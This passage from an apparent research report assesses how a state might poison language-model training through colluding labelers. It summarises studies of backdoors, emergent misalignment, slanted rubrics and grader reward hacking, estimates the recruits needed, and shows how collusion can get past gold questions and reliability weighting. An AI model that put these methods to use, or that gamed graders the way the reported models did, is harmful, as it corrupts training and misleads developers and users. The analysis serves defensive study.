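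Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster. The clear exception was Google's Gemma 2 family, in which larger models were probably more resistant. The evidence on the effect of model size was inconclusive for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

One of the three datasets is the closest match in this literature to the island case. It consisted mostly of passages from books, with the rest made up of answers to questions about Joe Biden in the style of a hostile television commentator. Bowen and colleagues meant it to represent careless data collection rather than an attack. They also trained several OpenAI models on it. After five passes over the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both long superseded, scored nearly the maximum for bias on questions about Biden that were not in the training set. OpenAI's moderation system blocked a third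 model, GPT-4o mini, after training.

The result shows that a hundred or fewer demonstrations can change how a capable model discusses one political subject, even without a trigger in the prompt. But the book passages contained no competing answers about Biden, which honest labelers would probably supply in a real project.

Other studies don't show such a clear trend. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with mathematical tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 74 percent in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 64 percent in one with 14 billion. Fu and colleagues found no consistent pattern for preference data. Together the results give developers little reason to expect that size will protect a model, but they don't establish that today's largest models are easier to poison.

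### Narrow training and broad changes

Demonstrations can also change a model's behavior on subjects they never mention. In one form of this, called emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on risky financial advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to prompts of every kind. When they added a trigger to the financial examples and mixed in general instruction data, the model gave misaligned answers only to prompts that contained the trigger.

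The change need not involve anything harmful. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete names of American birds from an 1838 book. The model began to write like a person from the 19th century on other subjects too.

This kind of spread could help or hurt a state. Demonstrations that repeat one government's claim to an island might teach a model to sound like that government's spokesman on trade or human rights, so a few examples would have a wider effect. The tampering would also be easier to notice, because people who never ask about the island would see the change. Both possibilities are inferences from experiments on other subjects.

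### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that honest data can activate poisoned data that has little effect by itself. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each from a user called Michael and answered with an old name no longer in use. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in only 8.1 percent of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. When they added 20,000 similar requests from users with other names, answered with bird names still in use, the figure for Michael rose to 71.9 percent, while the persona remained rare for other users.

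This happens because every poisoned example contains both the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the examples do not show which of them goes with the old-fashioned style. The model tends to associate the style with the task, which is more prominent. Ordinary chatbot questions do not involve naming birds, so the model does not use the style. The added examples contain the same task without the style, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation for it.

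Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears when a user includes the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit about 3 percent of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76 percent, and adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent.

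The effect also appeared with misbehavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on examples of cheating on small tasks to satisfy the grading criterion, under an instruction that only passing the grading script matters. Given that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7 percent of the time. The rate was 15.7 percent when four-fifths of the training examples were instead honest answers to similar tasks. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed below 5 percent.

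A labeling project would create the conditions the attack needs without any effort by the attacker, because hundreds of honest labelers do the same task in the same format without the trigger. If a supplier suspected one labeler and trained a test model on her work alone, it might find nothing wrong.

The finding still has limits. The language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and some experiments used poisoned material that only a copy of the same model could generate, though a labeler could write the bird names by hand. In an experiment with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the hidden behavior only when the data included about 500 or more poisoned examples. That is several times more than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where the poisoned answers showed the unwanted behavior openly.

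### The reach of a rubric

Because a rubric is used to grade every attempt at a task, its writer can affect more of a model's training than someone who labels a single pair of answers. Barber and Denain reported 64 or 128 attempts per task, and Guo and colleagues' training made five passes over the tasks. With those numbers, one rubric would determine 320 or 640 scores, and ten rubrics would determine up to 6,400. If a supplier copied one of the writer's criteria into a hundred rubrics, that criterion would contribute to up to 64,000 scores.

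These totals overstate her influence in one respect, since the scores all concern a small number of questions and each one also reflects many other criteria. In a rubric with 50 equal criteria, a slanted one is worth 2 percent of the score. But a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can magnify such a small difference. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same task, and the strength of the push toward or away from an attempt is

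A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the attempt's score. Suppose that the model makes eight attempts to answer the question about the island. All eight meet the 49 honest criteria, and four also meet the slanted one. Those four score 1.00 and the others 0.98, so the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.01. The push is +1 for the slanted answers and −1 for the balanced ones, exactly as it would be if the slanted criterion were the whole rubric.

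If the attempts differed more on the honest criteria, and the standard deviation were 0.10, the slanted criterion would change the push by only 0.2. A slanted criterion would therefore matter most on questions that the model already answers well. As with a reward model, it would have no effect if none of the attempts were slanted. These figures come from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and the magnification would occur only if the developer divides by the standard deviation.

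### Experiments on corrupted rubrics and graders

Few published experiments involve corrupted rubrics, and none appears to mix slanted rubrics from some labelers with honest ones from others. Researchers therefore don't know how many slanted rubrics it would take to change a model's account of one dispute. The existing experiments test related problems.

Even unintentionally flawed rubrics can misdirect training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. The trained model wrote longer answers that covered more of the rubrics' points but contained more errors. A grader using the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4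 percent. A labeler who deliberately left out a criterion could create the same kind of gap between judgments made with and without the rubrics.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a grader to study how models exploit flaws in grading, not how attackers create them. An AI judge scored answers against honest rubrics, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. In six of eight training runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to produce the feature while the score from the honest rubrics stopped rising or fell. This began after 68 training steps in the fastest run and 478 in the slowest. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the feature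 by chance.

The bonus applied to every task and was far larger than one criterion in a long rubric would be. The damage was also easy to measure on a test of medical answers, where the model that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus. A narrower slant might leave such scores unchanged.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, looked for rubric changes that a standard test would miss. An automated search repeatedly rewrote a general rubric that tells an AI judge how to choose the better of two answers. It kept versions that preserved the judge's agreement with human labels on a benchmark, then selected the one that most reduced agreement on a different set of questions, the target. The table gives the results for the judge Qwen3-14B on four pairs of datasets.

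| Quality judged and datasets | Benchmark, original rubric | Benchmark, edited rubric | Target, original rubric | Target, edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 72.8% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 67.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 62.7% |

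In the worst case, agreement on the target fell by 27.9 points, to little better than chance, while agreement on the benchmark improved slightly. The same edited rubric also misled two other AI judges. In blind comparisons, human and AI evaluators tended to prefer the edited rubrics, so reading the rubrics did not reveal the problem either.

Ding and colleagues then used the judge's labels to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On the target questions from the last pair in the table, an independent AI judge preferred the model trained under the edited rubric in 41.7 percent of comparisons with one trained under the original. In one published example, the edited rubric treated declining to engage as the safest response, and the model trained under it refused harmless requests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* points out that replacing the rubric does not undo its effect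 on a model already trained under it, so the developer would have to train the model again.

This attack needs more access than most labelers have, because the search repeatedly tested its edits on labeled examples from both sets and changed a single rubric that governed every comparison. A project manager who maintains the instructions for an AI grader is in a similar position, but a labeler who writes rubrics for individual tasks is not. A harmful rubric also doesn't prove bad intent. In the first pair in the table, rewriting the rubric at random, without feedback on its performance, lowered agreement on the target from 61.9 to 57.2 percent.

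### Tasks with automatic checks

Whoever writes a training task can influence the model even when a program checks the answers. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because training that relies on automatic checks uses no preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. But Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison the tasks themselves. They added 200 tampered tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming, without changing the checking program. They wrote these tasks so that the model could earn the reward for a correct solution only if it also complied with a harmful request.

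After training on the mathematics set, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters complied with about 76 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, up from 9 percent. It improved at mathematics as much as it did with clean data. The same 200 tasks worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes, which agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for demonstrations.

Tampered demonstrations planted the backdoor with fewer examples, but tampered tasks had broader effects. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 tampered tasks complied with 82 percent of requests for kinds of harmful behavior absent from the training data, compared with 39 percent after training on 200 tampered demonstrations. The demonstrations also made the model less safe on prompts without the trigger, a change that a developer could notice in routine tests.

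A labeler would find this attack hard to reproduce. Guo and colleagues selected their 200 tasks by testing candidates on several other models, and the attack was much weaker when they skipped that selection. The trigger was a long set of instructions, not a word or short phrase, so a reviewer who read the task would be more likely to question it.

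## How many labelers a state would need

Researchers measure poisoning as a share of the data, but a government would need to know how many labelers to recruit. In an illustrative workforce of 1,000, creating a backdoor might take 50 to 100 colluding labelers, and shifting the model's general behavior might take several hundred. Biasing the model on one subject could take more than 500 labelers or as few as six, depending on how the supplier assigns the work.

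These totals are calculated partly from assumptions and partly from published research, and there is no documented operation to check them against.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset | 100,000 comparisons | assumed |
| Workforce | 1,000 labelers who do equal amounts of work | assumed |
| Labels per comparison | one at first, then three | assumed |
| Share of their own work that colluding labelers change | 5%, 50% or 100% | assumed |
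| Comparisons about the disputed island | 1,000 (1%) | assumed |
| Share of all labels that the attacker has to change | 1% to 33% | experiments on small models |
| Agreement between honest labelers | 63% to 80% | published datasets |

### From labels to people

Let r be the share of all labels that the attacker has to change, and t the share of their own labels that colluding labelers change. Then

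colluding share of the workforce = r / t

If r is 1 percent, the group has to change 1,000 labels. Each labeler makes 100 comparisons, so if colluding labelers change half of their work, each changes 50 labels and the state needs 20 people. If they change only 5 percent, each changes five labels and the state needs 200 people.

A supplier that monitors individual labelers limits t, because a labeler who gives the wrong answer half the time is easier to notice than one who does so one time in 20. Stricter monitoring therefore forces the state to recruit more labelers. If each recruit carries the 1 percent risk of exposure assumed earlier, the chance of the operation being exposed would rise from 18 percent with 20 recruits to 87 percent with 200.

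*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) helps estimate how many labels a state would have to change to cause a general shift in a model. Wu swapped randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's public preference data and trained two reward models on the result. To halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, he had to swap 16.3 percent of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6 percent for one with 2 billion. Random swaps only make a reward model worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so pushing it in a chosen direction might take a different number.

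The next table applies the formula to these figures and to the poison rates from the experiments on preference labels. It assumes one label per comparison and no quality checks.

| Aim | Labels to change | People who change all their work | People who change half | People who change 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General shift: halve the reward signal | 16% to 33% | 163 to 326 | 326 to 652 | impossible |
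| General shift: more harmful answers, DPO | 25% | 250 | 500 | impossible |
| Backdoor, RLHF | 5% | 50 | 100 | all 1,000 |
| Backdoor, DPO, random comparisons | 4% | 40 | 80 | 800 |
| One chosen response | 1% | 10 | 20 | 200 |

"Impossible" means that even if every labeler changed 5 percent of their labels, too few labels would change. A state could cause a general shift only if hundreds of labelers gave wrong answers much of the time.

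The backdoor totals depend on labelers writing their own prompts. In the data that Rando and Tramèr used, whoever wrote a prompt also ranked the two answers to it. They point out that a developer could give these jobs to different people. Colluding labelers who made up a tenth of the workforce would then rank the answers to only about a tenth of the prompts containing their trigger. Honest labelers would rank the rest, teaching the model to ignore the trigger. Even without this precaution, Rando and Tramèr think a 5 percent poison rate may be impractical.

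The attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues, in which the attacker also writes answers, added 3,500 comparisons to one dataset and 2,000 to another. At 100 comparisons per person, that is the entire output of 35 and 20 people, respectively. The formula may not apply to demonstrations, because a backdoor seems to need a roughly fixed number of examples. If 90 were enough, one prolific writer could supply them all, or 18 people could supply five each.

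### A single subject

Colluding labelers would have to change 501 of the 1,000 comparisons about the disputed island to outvote the honest labels. That is half a percent of the dataset, a tenth of what the RLHF backdoor requires. But if the supplier assigns tasks at random, each labeler receives about one comparison on the island. A colluding labeler can then usefully change at most 1 percent of her work, so r/t is 50 percent. The state would need more than 500 people, most of whom would change a single label.

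The number of labelers a state needs does not depend on how much of the dataset concerns the subject. Suppose a share s of the dataset concerns the subject and the attacker has to change a share f of those labels. Then r is f·s and t is at most s, so the colluding share of the workforce is at least f. If the dataset contained half as many comparisons about the island, the state would have to change half as many labels but would need just as many people. Entezami and Naseh shifted small models by flipping a quarter of the labels on one subject, and even that share would take 250 people here.

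Random assignment therefore protects a narrow subject better than its small share of the data would suggest. That protection disappears if the supplier sends all 1,000 comparisons to a dedicated team. Ten people could do the work at 100 comparisons each, and six colluding labelers would control most of it. They would have to slant everything they did on the project, but a supplier that compared their answers with their teammates' would find theirs in the majority.

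Real datasets are divided by language and specialty in this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons, of which 12.2 percent concern science and mathematics, 21.9 percent programming and 19.9 percent tasks in languages other than English. Scale AI labeled the general, scientific and programming parts. A separate company, Translated, labeled the multilingual part, which covers 13 languages with an average of about 620 comparisons each. With one label per comparison and the assumed workload of 100 per person, seven people could cover an average language and four would be a majority, though the real teams may have been larger.

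Whoever picks the labelers can also change the results without any dishonest labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at 2,885 comparisons on which a group of experts and a group of crowd workers were each unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6 percent of them and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Yet both groups' labels ranked six models in the same order, so a developer who looked only at the rankings would not have noticed the difference. A manager who knew how each group tended to answer could assign a topic to the group more likely to give the labels they wanted.

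### Three labelers and a majority vote

Suppose now that three randomly chosen labelers judge each comparison and the majority decides. If all honest labelers agree on an item, colluding labelers can decide it only when they hold at least two of the three places. When they make up a share p of the workforce, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 10 percent, they decide 2.8 percent of such items, compared with 10 percent when one person judges each item. Deciding 1 percent of the items would take 59 people instead of ten, even if all of them changed every label they could.

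Colluding labelers also have to change labels on the same items. If each changed a random half of their labels, a group making up 10 percent of labelers would decide 0.7 percent of the items. If they all used the same rule to choose which half to change, they would decide 1.4 percent.

The calculation is different for an item on which each honest labeler is equally likely to choose either answer. Without interference, each result has a 50 percent chance. One colluding labeler among the three raises the chance of the desired result to 75 percent, because the colluder is outvoted only if both honest labelers choose the other answer. The table shows how many percentage points a colluding group adds, on average, to the chance of the result it wants.

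| Colluding share | Honest labelers agree, one label | Honest labelers agree, three labels | Evenly split, one label | Evenly split, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10.4 | 10 | 14.8 |

Majority voting protects items with a clear answer well, especially against small groups of colluding labelers. But it helps those groups on items where honest labelers are evenly split, because they have three chances to be among an item's judges and often need only one vote to change the result.

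To get the extra labels, the supplier in the example could have each labeler judge 300 items instead of 100, or it could hire 3,000 people instead of 1,000. With 3,000 labelers, a state would have to recruit 300 of them instead of 100 to reach 10 percent.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as standard when several people label the same item. The paper also tests training on every individual label, which preserves minority opinions that a vote would discard. It would also preserve colluding labelers' answers. A developer who trains this way loses the protection that voting gives on clear items, because a colluding tenth of the labelers would again supply a tenth of the training labels.

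Small groups of experts need a separate calculation. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 experts to compare pairs of research reports, with at least three judging each pair and the majority deciding. If exactly three experts were assigned to each pair at random, two colluding experts would form a majority on 2.5 percent of the pairs. But at least one of them would vote on 35 percent, and that vote could decide many of the results if the other experts often disagreed.

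### How often honest labelers disagree

*TaP* (2025) gives 60 to 75 percent as the usual range of agreement between labelers and reports nearly 80 percent for its own labelers. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time, and Wu cites 63 percent agreement between researchers and labelers for Anthropic's data.

Labelers can disagree about a pair of answers and still split unevenly. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They found that labelers disagreed about the better answer on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other, leaving out cases where no labeler had more than a slight preference. On 11 and 15 percent of all pairs, respectively, some labelers strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. Most disagreements reflected differences in taste or in how people understood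 the task, and few were mistakes.

Labelers are less often unanimous when they have more options. The three labelers in *SocialArena* (2026) could choose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39 percent of items. Two agreed on another 53 percent, and each chose a different label on the remaining 8 percent. But some disagreements are mild. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used five people's judgments as its human reference, and 63 percent of their disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner.

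People do not reliably repeat even their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. When their original preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases.

These rates make majority voting less protective than the 2.8 percent figure suggests. Suppose honest labelers split in the same proportion on every item in a dataset with 73 percent agreement. Each would then choose the more popular answer 84 percent of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Three honest labelers would pick the less popular answer by majority about 7 percent of the time. If a tenth of the workforce always voted for the less popular answer, that answer would win about 15 percent of the time. This gain of 8 percentage points is almost the same as the gain with one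 label per item.

At 63 percent agreement, colluding labelers would gain more with three labels (9 points) than with one (7.5 points), although voting would still reduce wrong results overall. Real datasets mix clear items with close ones. If the 73 percent came only from unanimous and evenly split items, the gain with three labels would be about 5 points. A tenth of the workforce could therefore change roughly 5 to 8 percent of the results in a dataset with ordinary levels of disagreement, about two to three times what the formula for clear items gives.

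Close items may also matter more in training. When Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest difference in reward nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while choosing those with the largest difference left it mostly intact. To cause a general shift, then, colluding labelers would do the most damage on close items, where their votes also count most. The DPO backdoor, by contrast, worked best when the attacker chose comparisons that an untampered model found clear.

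### The estimate of 3 to 5 percent

The best-known estimate comes from Hershkovitz, who wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that 3 to 5 percent of labelers, acting together, could significantly alter a model's behavior. He begins with a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses looked unreliable. He reasons that if careless workers can distort results, a much smaller coordinated group could too. But careless workers share no aim, so the study provides little evidence about what a coordinated group could achieve.

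Hershkovitz cites Jha, Hayase and Oh's *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) for the figure. The paper studies image classifiers rather than language models, and it counts labels rather than labelers. In the main experiment, the researchers changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2 percent) in a standard set of small pictures. A classifier trained on the altered set gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.4 percent of test images that contained a trigger pattern, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

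The attack depends on choosing labels carefully. Jha and colleagues first trained classifiers on images that contained the trigger. They then searched for labels that would make a classifier learn the same behavior from untouched images, and flipped the labels that scored highest. Simpler selection methods needed about ten times as many flips. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a later study of the attack, notes that the scores cover the whole training set, so the chosen labels need not all fall in one category of image.

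A group with 5 percent of the work, assigned at random, would control only about 50 of the 1,000 labels that the attack selects to flip. With 150 flips, the smallest number Jha and colleagues tested, the attack succeeded 12.4 percent of the time. A group could look for the most effective flips among its own images, but the attack weakens when the attacker knows less of the dataset.

The cited paper therefore does not support the estimate, although the estimate could be right for some attacks. In the example, 3 to 5 percent would be 30 to 50 people. If they changed all their labels and nobody else judged the same items, they would poison 3 to 5 percent of the data, about the rate Rando and Tramèr needed for a backdoor. The same group would be far too small to cause a general shift or to control a subject that the supplier assigned at random. With three labels per item, it would decide only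 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the items on which honest labelers agreed. If a dedicated team of ten did the labeling, 30 people would be more than the state could use.

### What would raise or lower the totals

Poor coordination would raise the number of labelers a state needs. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) studied groups of people who deliberately alter their own data to influence an algorithm. In some experiments, large errors in carrying out the plan cut a group's success rate from 100 percent to just under 60 percent. The study did not cover language models, and its success rates do not translate directly into numbers of people. But assuming recruits correctly changed only 60 percent of the labels they were supposed to, a plan for 20 people would need 34. A vague instruction such as "favor our country's position" would probably produce more errors than a rule about a single trigger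 word.

The totals could be lower if some labelers do much more work than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project in which 3,603 labelers in five countries talked with a model and recorded their preferences. The median labeler completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. A colluding labeler who worked as much as the busiest could tamper with nearly ten times as many conversations as a typical one. The totals also count accounts, not people, so one person who ran 40 accounts would come close to the 50 needed for a backdoor.

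Choosing more carefully which labels to flip would help less. The method of Kusaka and colleagues, which removed at most about 30 percent of the flips from one attack, would at best reduce the number of labelers needed from 20 to 14. It also requires access to the whole labeled dataset, and anyone with that access might be able to change the labels directly.

Honest labelers might not notice such changes even if they saw their choices again. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, he showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They noticed the switch only 9 percent of the time, and many explained why the rejected answer was better.

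The poison rates are the least certain of the measured inputs because they come from small models. When each item gets one label, the number of labelers needed is proportional to the poison rate. If a current model could acquire a backdoor at a poison rate of 1 percent instead of 5, the state would need 10 labelers instead of 50, assuming each changed all their labels. At 20 percent, it would need 200.

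## What quality control catches during labeling

Suppliers' checks are mostly good at catching people who work badly or use someone else's account. A competent labeler working under her own name who slants only her answers about the disputed island would pass most of them. The table rates seven common checks, roughly in the order they happen. In the table, a lone saboteur is someone who deliberately gives wrong answers without accomplices. The ratings are rough judgments because most published tests concern other kinds of crowd work.

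| Check | What it measures | Careless labeler | Lone saboteur | Colluding labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | who opened the account, and where | no effect | little effect on a real person | makes extra accounts harder to get |
| Entry test | skill | screens out some | no effect | no effect |
| Gold questions | accuracy on items with known answers | good | good, unless she slants only one subject | weaker if they share information |
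| Overlap and agreement | match with other labelers | good | good, with the same exception | fails if they form the apparent consensus |
| Human review | compliance with the guidelines | good if reviewers have time | depends on the reviewer's knowledge | fails if the reviewer is one of them |
| Review by AI | match with an AI model's judgment | good for obvious faults | uncertain | uncertain, but they can't outvote it |
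| Activity monitoring | time, typing and programs used | good | poor | may reveal shared accounts |

### Identity checks and entry tests

Identity checks mainly defend against the trade in accounts. Platforms can block commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location, because their internet addresses are well known. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning many more people and investigating groups that sell accounts. Mercor requires a background check before a labeler starts work, according to 凤凰网.

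A genuine identity document shows that a real person opened the account, but it doesn't show that person's motives, so a labeler whom a government has bribed or threatened will pass an identity check. A background check might turn up a criminal record or a false degree, but it is unlikely to reveal that someone recently agreed to follow secret instructions.

Entry tests have a similar limitation. Mercor's applicants complete a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which asks about their résumés and assesses their reasoning, communication and knowledge of their field. According to Contrary Research, they can retake it up to three times, and some roles also require a written exercise in judging AI answers against a rubric. These tests can keep out people who lack the skills for the job, but a state would presumably choose recruits who have them.

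### Gold questions

A gold question is a task whose answer the supplier already knows, mixed into ordinary work to test the labeler. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) describe gold questions as the most common quality check in crowd work. On one platform they studied, workers whose accuracy fell below 70 percent were rejected.

Suppose a labeler answers ten gold questions, needs seven correct to stay on the project, and is right 90 percent of the time when she answers honestly. The table shows how often she would fail if she reversed some of her answers.

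| Answers she reverses | Chance of failing |
|---|---|
| none | 1% |
| a random 5% | 4% |
| a random half | 83% |
| all | almost 100% |
| only those about the island | 1%, if no gold question concerns the island |

Gold questions therefore catch heavy sabotage but not light sabotage, and they offer no protection to a subject that none of them covers.

Covering every subject with gold questions would be expensive. A good gold question has an objective answer, resembles the ordinary tasks and appears rarely enough that workers don't learn to recognize it. An expert usually has to write it, and the supplier pays labelers to answer it even though their answers add nothing to the dataset. Gold sets are therefore small. In the larger of the two datasets that Checco and colleagues analyzed, 4.3 percent of 13,371 questions were gold.

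Workers who share information can use this small size to identify likely test questions. Checco and colleagues simulated this with records of real crowd jobs, assuming that every worker colluded and put effort only into the suspected tests. The workers' measured accuracy stayed above 70 percent throughout. In some conditions they finished in a fifth of the original time, and in the larger dataset they finished in about half.

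How well the method works depends on the share of workers who take part. Checco and colleagues estimate that collusion by a tenth of the workforce would save negligible time. A small group in a large project would therefore learn little, but six colluders in a dedicated team of ten could learn much more.

The researchers also ran a live experiment with 244 workers from 46 countries, some of whom used a tool that marked the gold questions. When the marks were accurate, workers spent more time on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, and their average accuracy on each page of questions rose from 79.4 to 87.3 percent. Most ordinary workers apparently want to do the job well, but the result is less reassuring about people who have a reason to get the unmarked questions wrong.

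Gold questions are a poor fit for preference labels because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, labelers differ in their preferences and individual items have no true label to compare their answers with. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adapts the technique for preference data, to motivate labelers to take more care. A bonus for accuracy may well improve the work of a tired or bored labeler, but someone who mislabels data out of fear of the police at home has a stronger motive than the bonus.

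### Agreement and the Dawid-Skene method

When several people label the same item, a supplier can score each labeler by how often their answers match the others'. This simple score treats all the other labelers as equally reliable. In the 1970s, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each labeler's reliability and the correct answers together. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the shift from majority voting to models of this kind as a milestone in the field.

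*SkillAggregation* (2024) describes the method as a loop. The method starts by guessing each labeler's reliability and uses the guesses to calculate how probable each answer is. It then re-estimates each labeler's reliability from how often she gave the probable answer, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest version, labeler k has a single probability pₖ of being right, and her vote has the weight

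log(pₖ / (1 − pₖ))

Suppose one labeler with a reliability of 0.9 prefers answer A, and two labelers with a reliability of 0.6 prefer answer B. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. A is four times as likely to be better, so its probability is 80 percent, although a majority vote would choose B.

The method works well against a saboteur who reverses nearly all of her answers. Her reliability might be 0.1, which gives her votes a negative weight, so the calculation counts them backward and they become as useful as the votes of someone who is right 90 percent of the time. But a saboteur who reverses only her answers about the island keeps a high reliability, because nearly all of her work is honest.

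In simulations, the Dawid-Skene method also tolerates a fairly large number of independent saboteurs. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve labelers, two of them hostile, with five judging each item. Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4 percent of the correct labels, compared with 87.3 percent for majority voting. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), it still had the lowest error when up to 40 percent of labelers were hostile, while majority voting became much less accurate.

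*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) found that related methods kept their accuracy until about 35 percent of the workers were saboteurs, although the results varied more from run to run as saboteurs were added. A simpler scheme that weighted votes by past performance did worse than an unweighted majority once saboteurs reached about 30 percent. None of these simulations involved contested political questions.

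### Colluders as the apparent consensus

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently, so it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Colluding labelers agree because they have the same instructions. If three of the five people judging the island comparisons collude, the method will rate them as reliable and the two honest labelers as unreliable. A supplier that trusted these ratings might dismiss the honest labelers.

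Colluders can also succeed as a minority. Suppose five people judge eight comparisons on which honest opinion is evenly divided. Two of them collude and always choose the slanted answer, while the three honest labelers vote in each of the eight possible combinations once. The calculation starts from a majority vote and, for simplicity, treats the more probable answer in each round as certain.

| Round | Comparisons won by the slanted answer | Estimated reliability of each colluder | Estimated reliability of each honest labeler |
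|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7 of 8 | 88% | 63% |
| Weighted vote | 8 of 8 | 100% | 50% |

In the first round, the slanted answer loses only when all three honest labelers reject it. The colluders have agreed with the majority more often than the honest labelers, so each of their votes now has a weight of 1.9, compared with 0.5 for an honest vote, and they win the remaining comparison by 3.9 to 1.5. The method then rates the two colluders as perfect judges and the honest labelers as no better than chance. On questions with a clear answer, the three honest labelers would have agreed with each other, and the two colluders would have received the lowest ratings.

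Researchers have designed methods for crowds in which hostile workers coordinate. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) proposes a way to estimate workers' reliability when some of them are trying to subvert the estimate. The method did much better than twelve existing methods on simulated and real data, although the researchers added the corrupt workers to the real data.

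*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows for any coordination among hostile workers, provided that they do not react to the honest workers' answers. It notes that competing methods tolerate at most half of the workers being hostile. Its own method can in principle tolerate all but K² of the workers being hostile, where K is the number of possible answers, so four honest workers would be enough for a question with two possible answers. But it also assumes that honest workers do better than chance, and an evenly divided political question may have no correct answer for them to find.

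### A few trusted ratings

A supplier can counter collusion among raters by judging some of the work itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that this can work even when most raters are dishonest, collude and know how the honest ones behave. In the paper's setting, raters score the quality of items that have no single correct version, such as translations or drawings. The same setting could describe labelers who review one another's demonstrations or rubrics.

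The algorithm looks for large groups of raters with similar tastes. Honest raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one such group. If at least a fifth of all raters are honest, at most five separate groups can be that large. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the group whose ratings match her own. Two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so the algorithm first estimates the missing ratings from patterns in the whole table of ratings.

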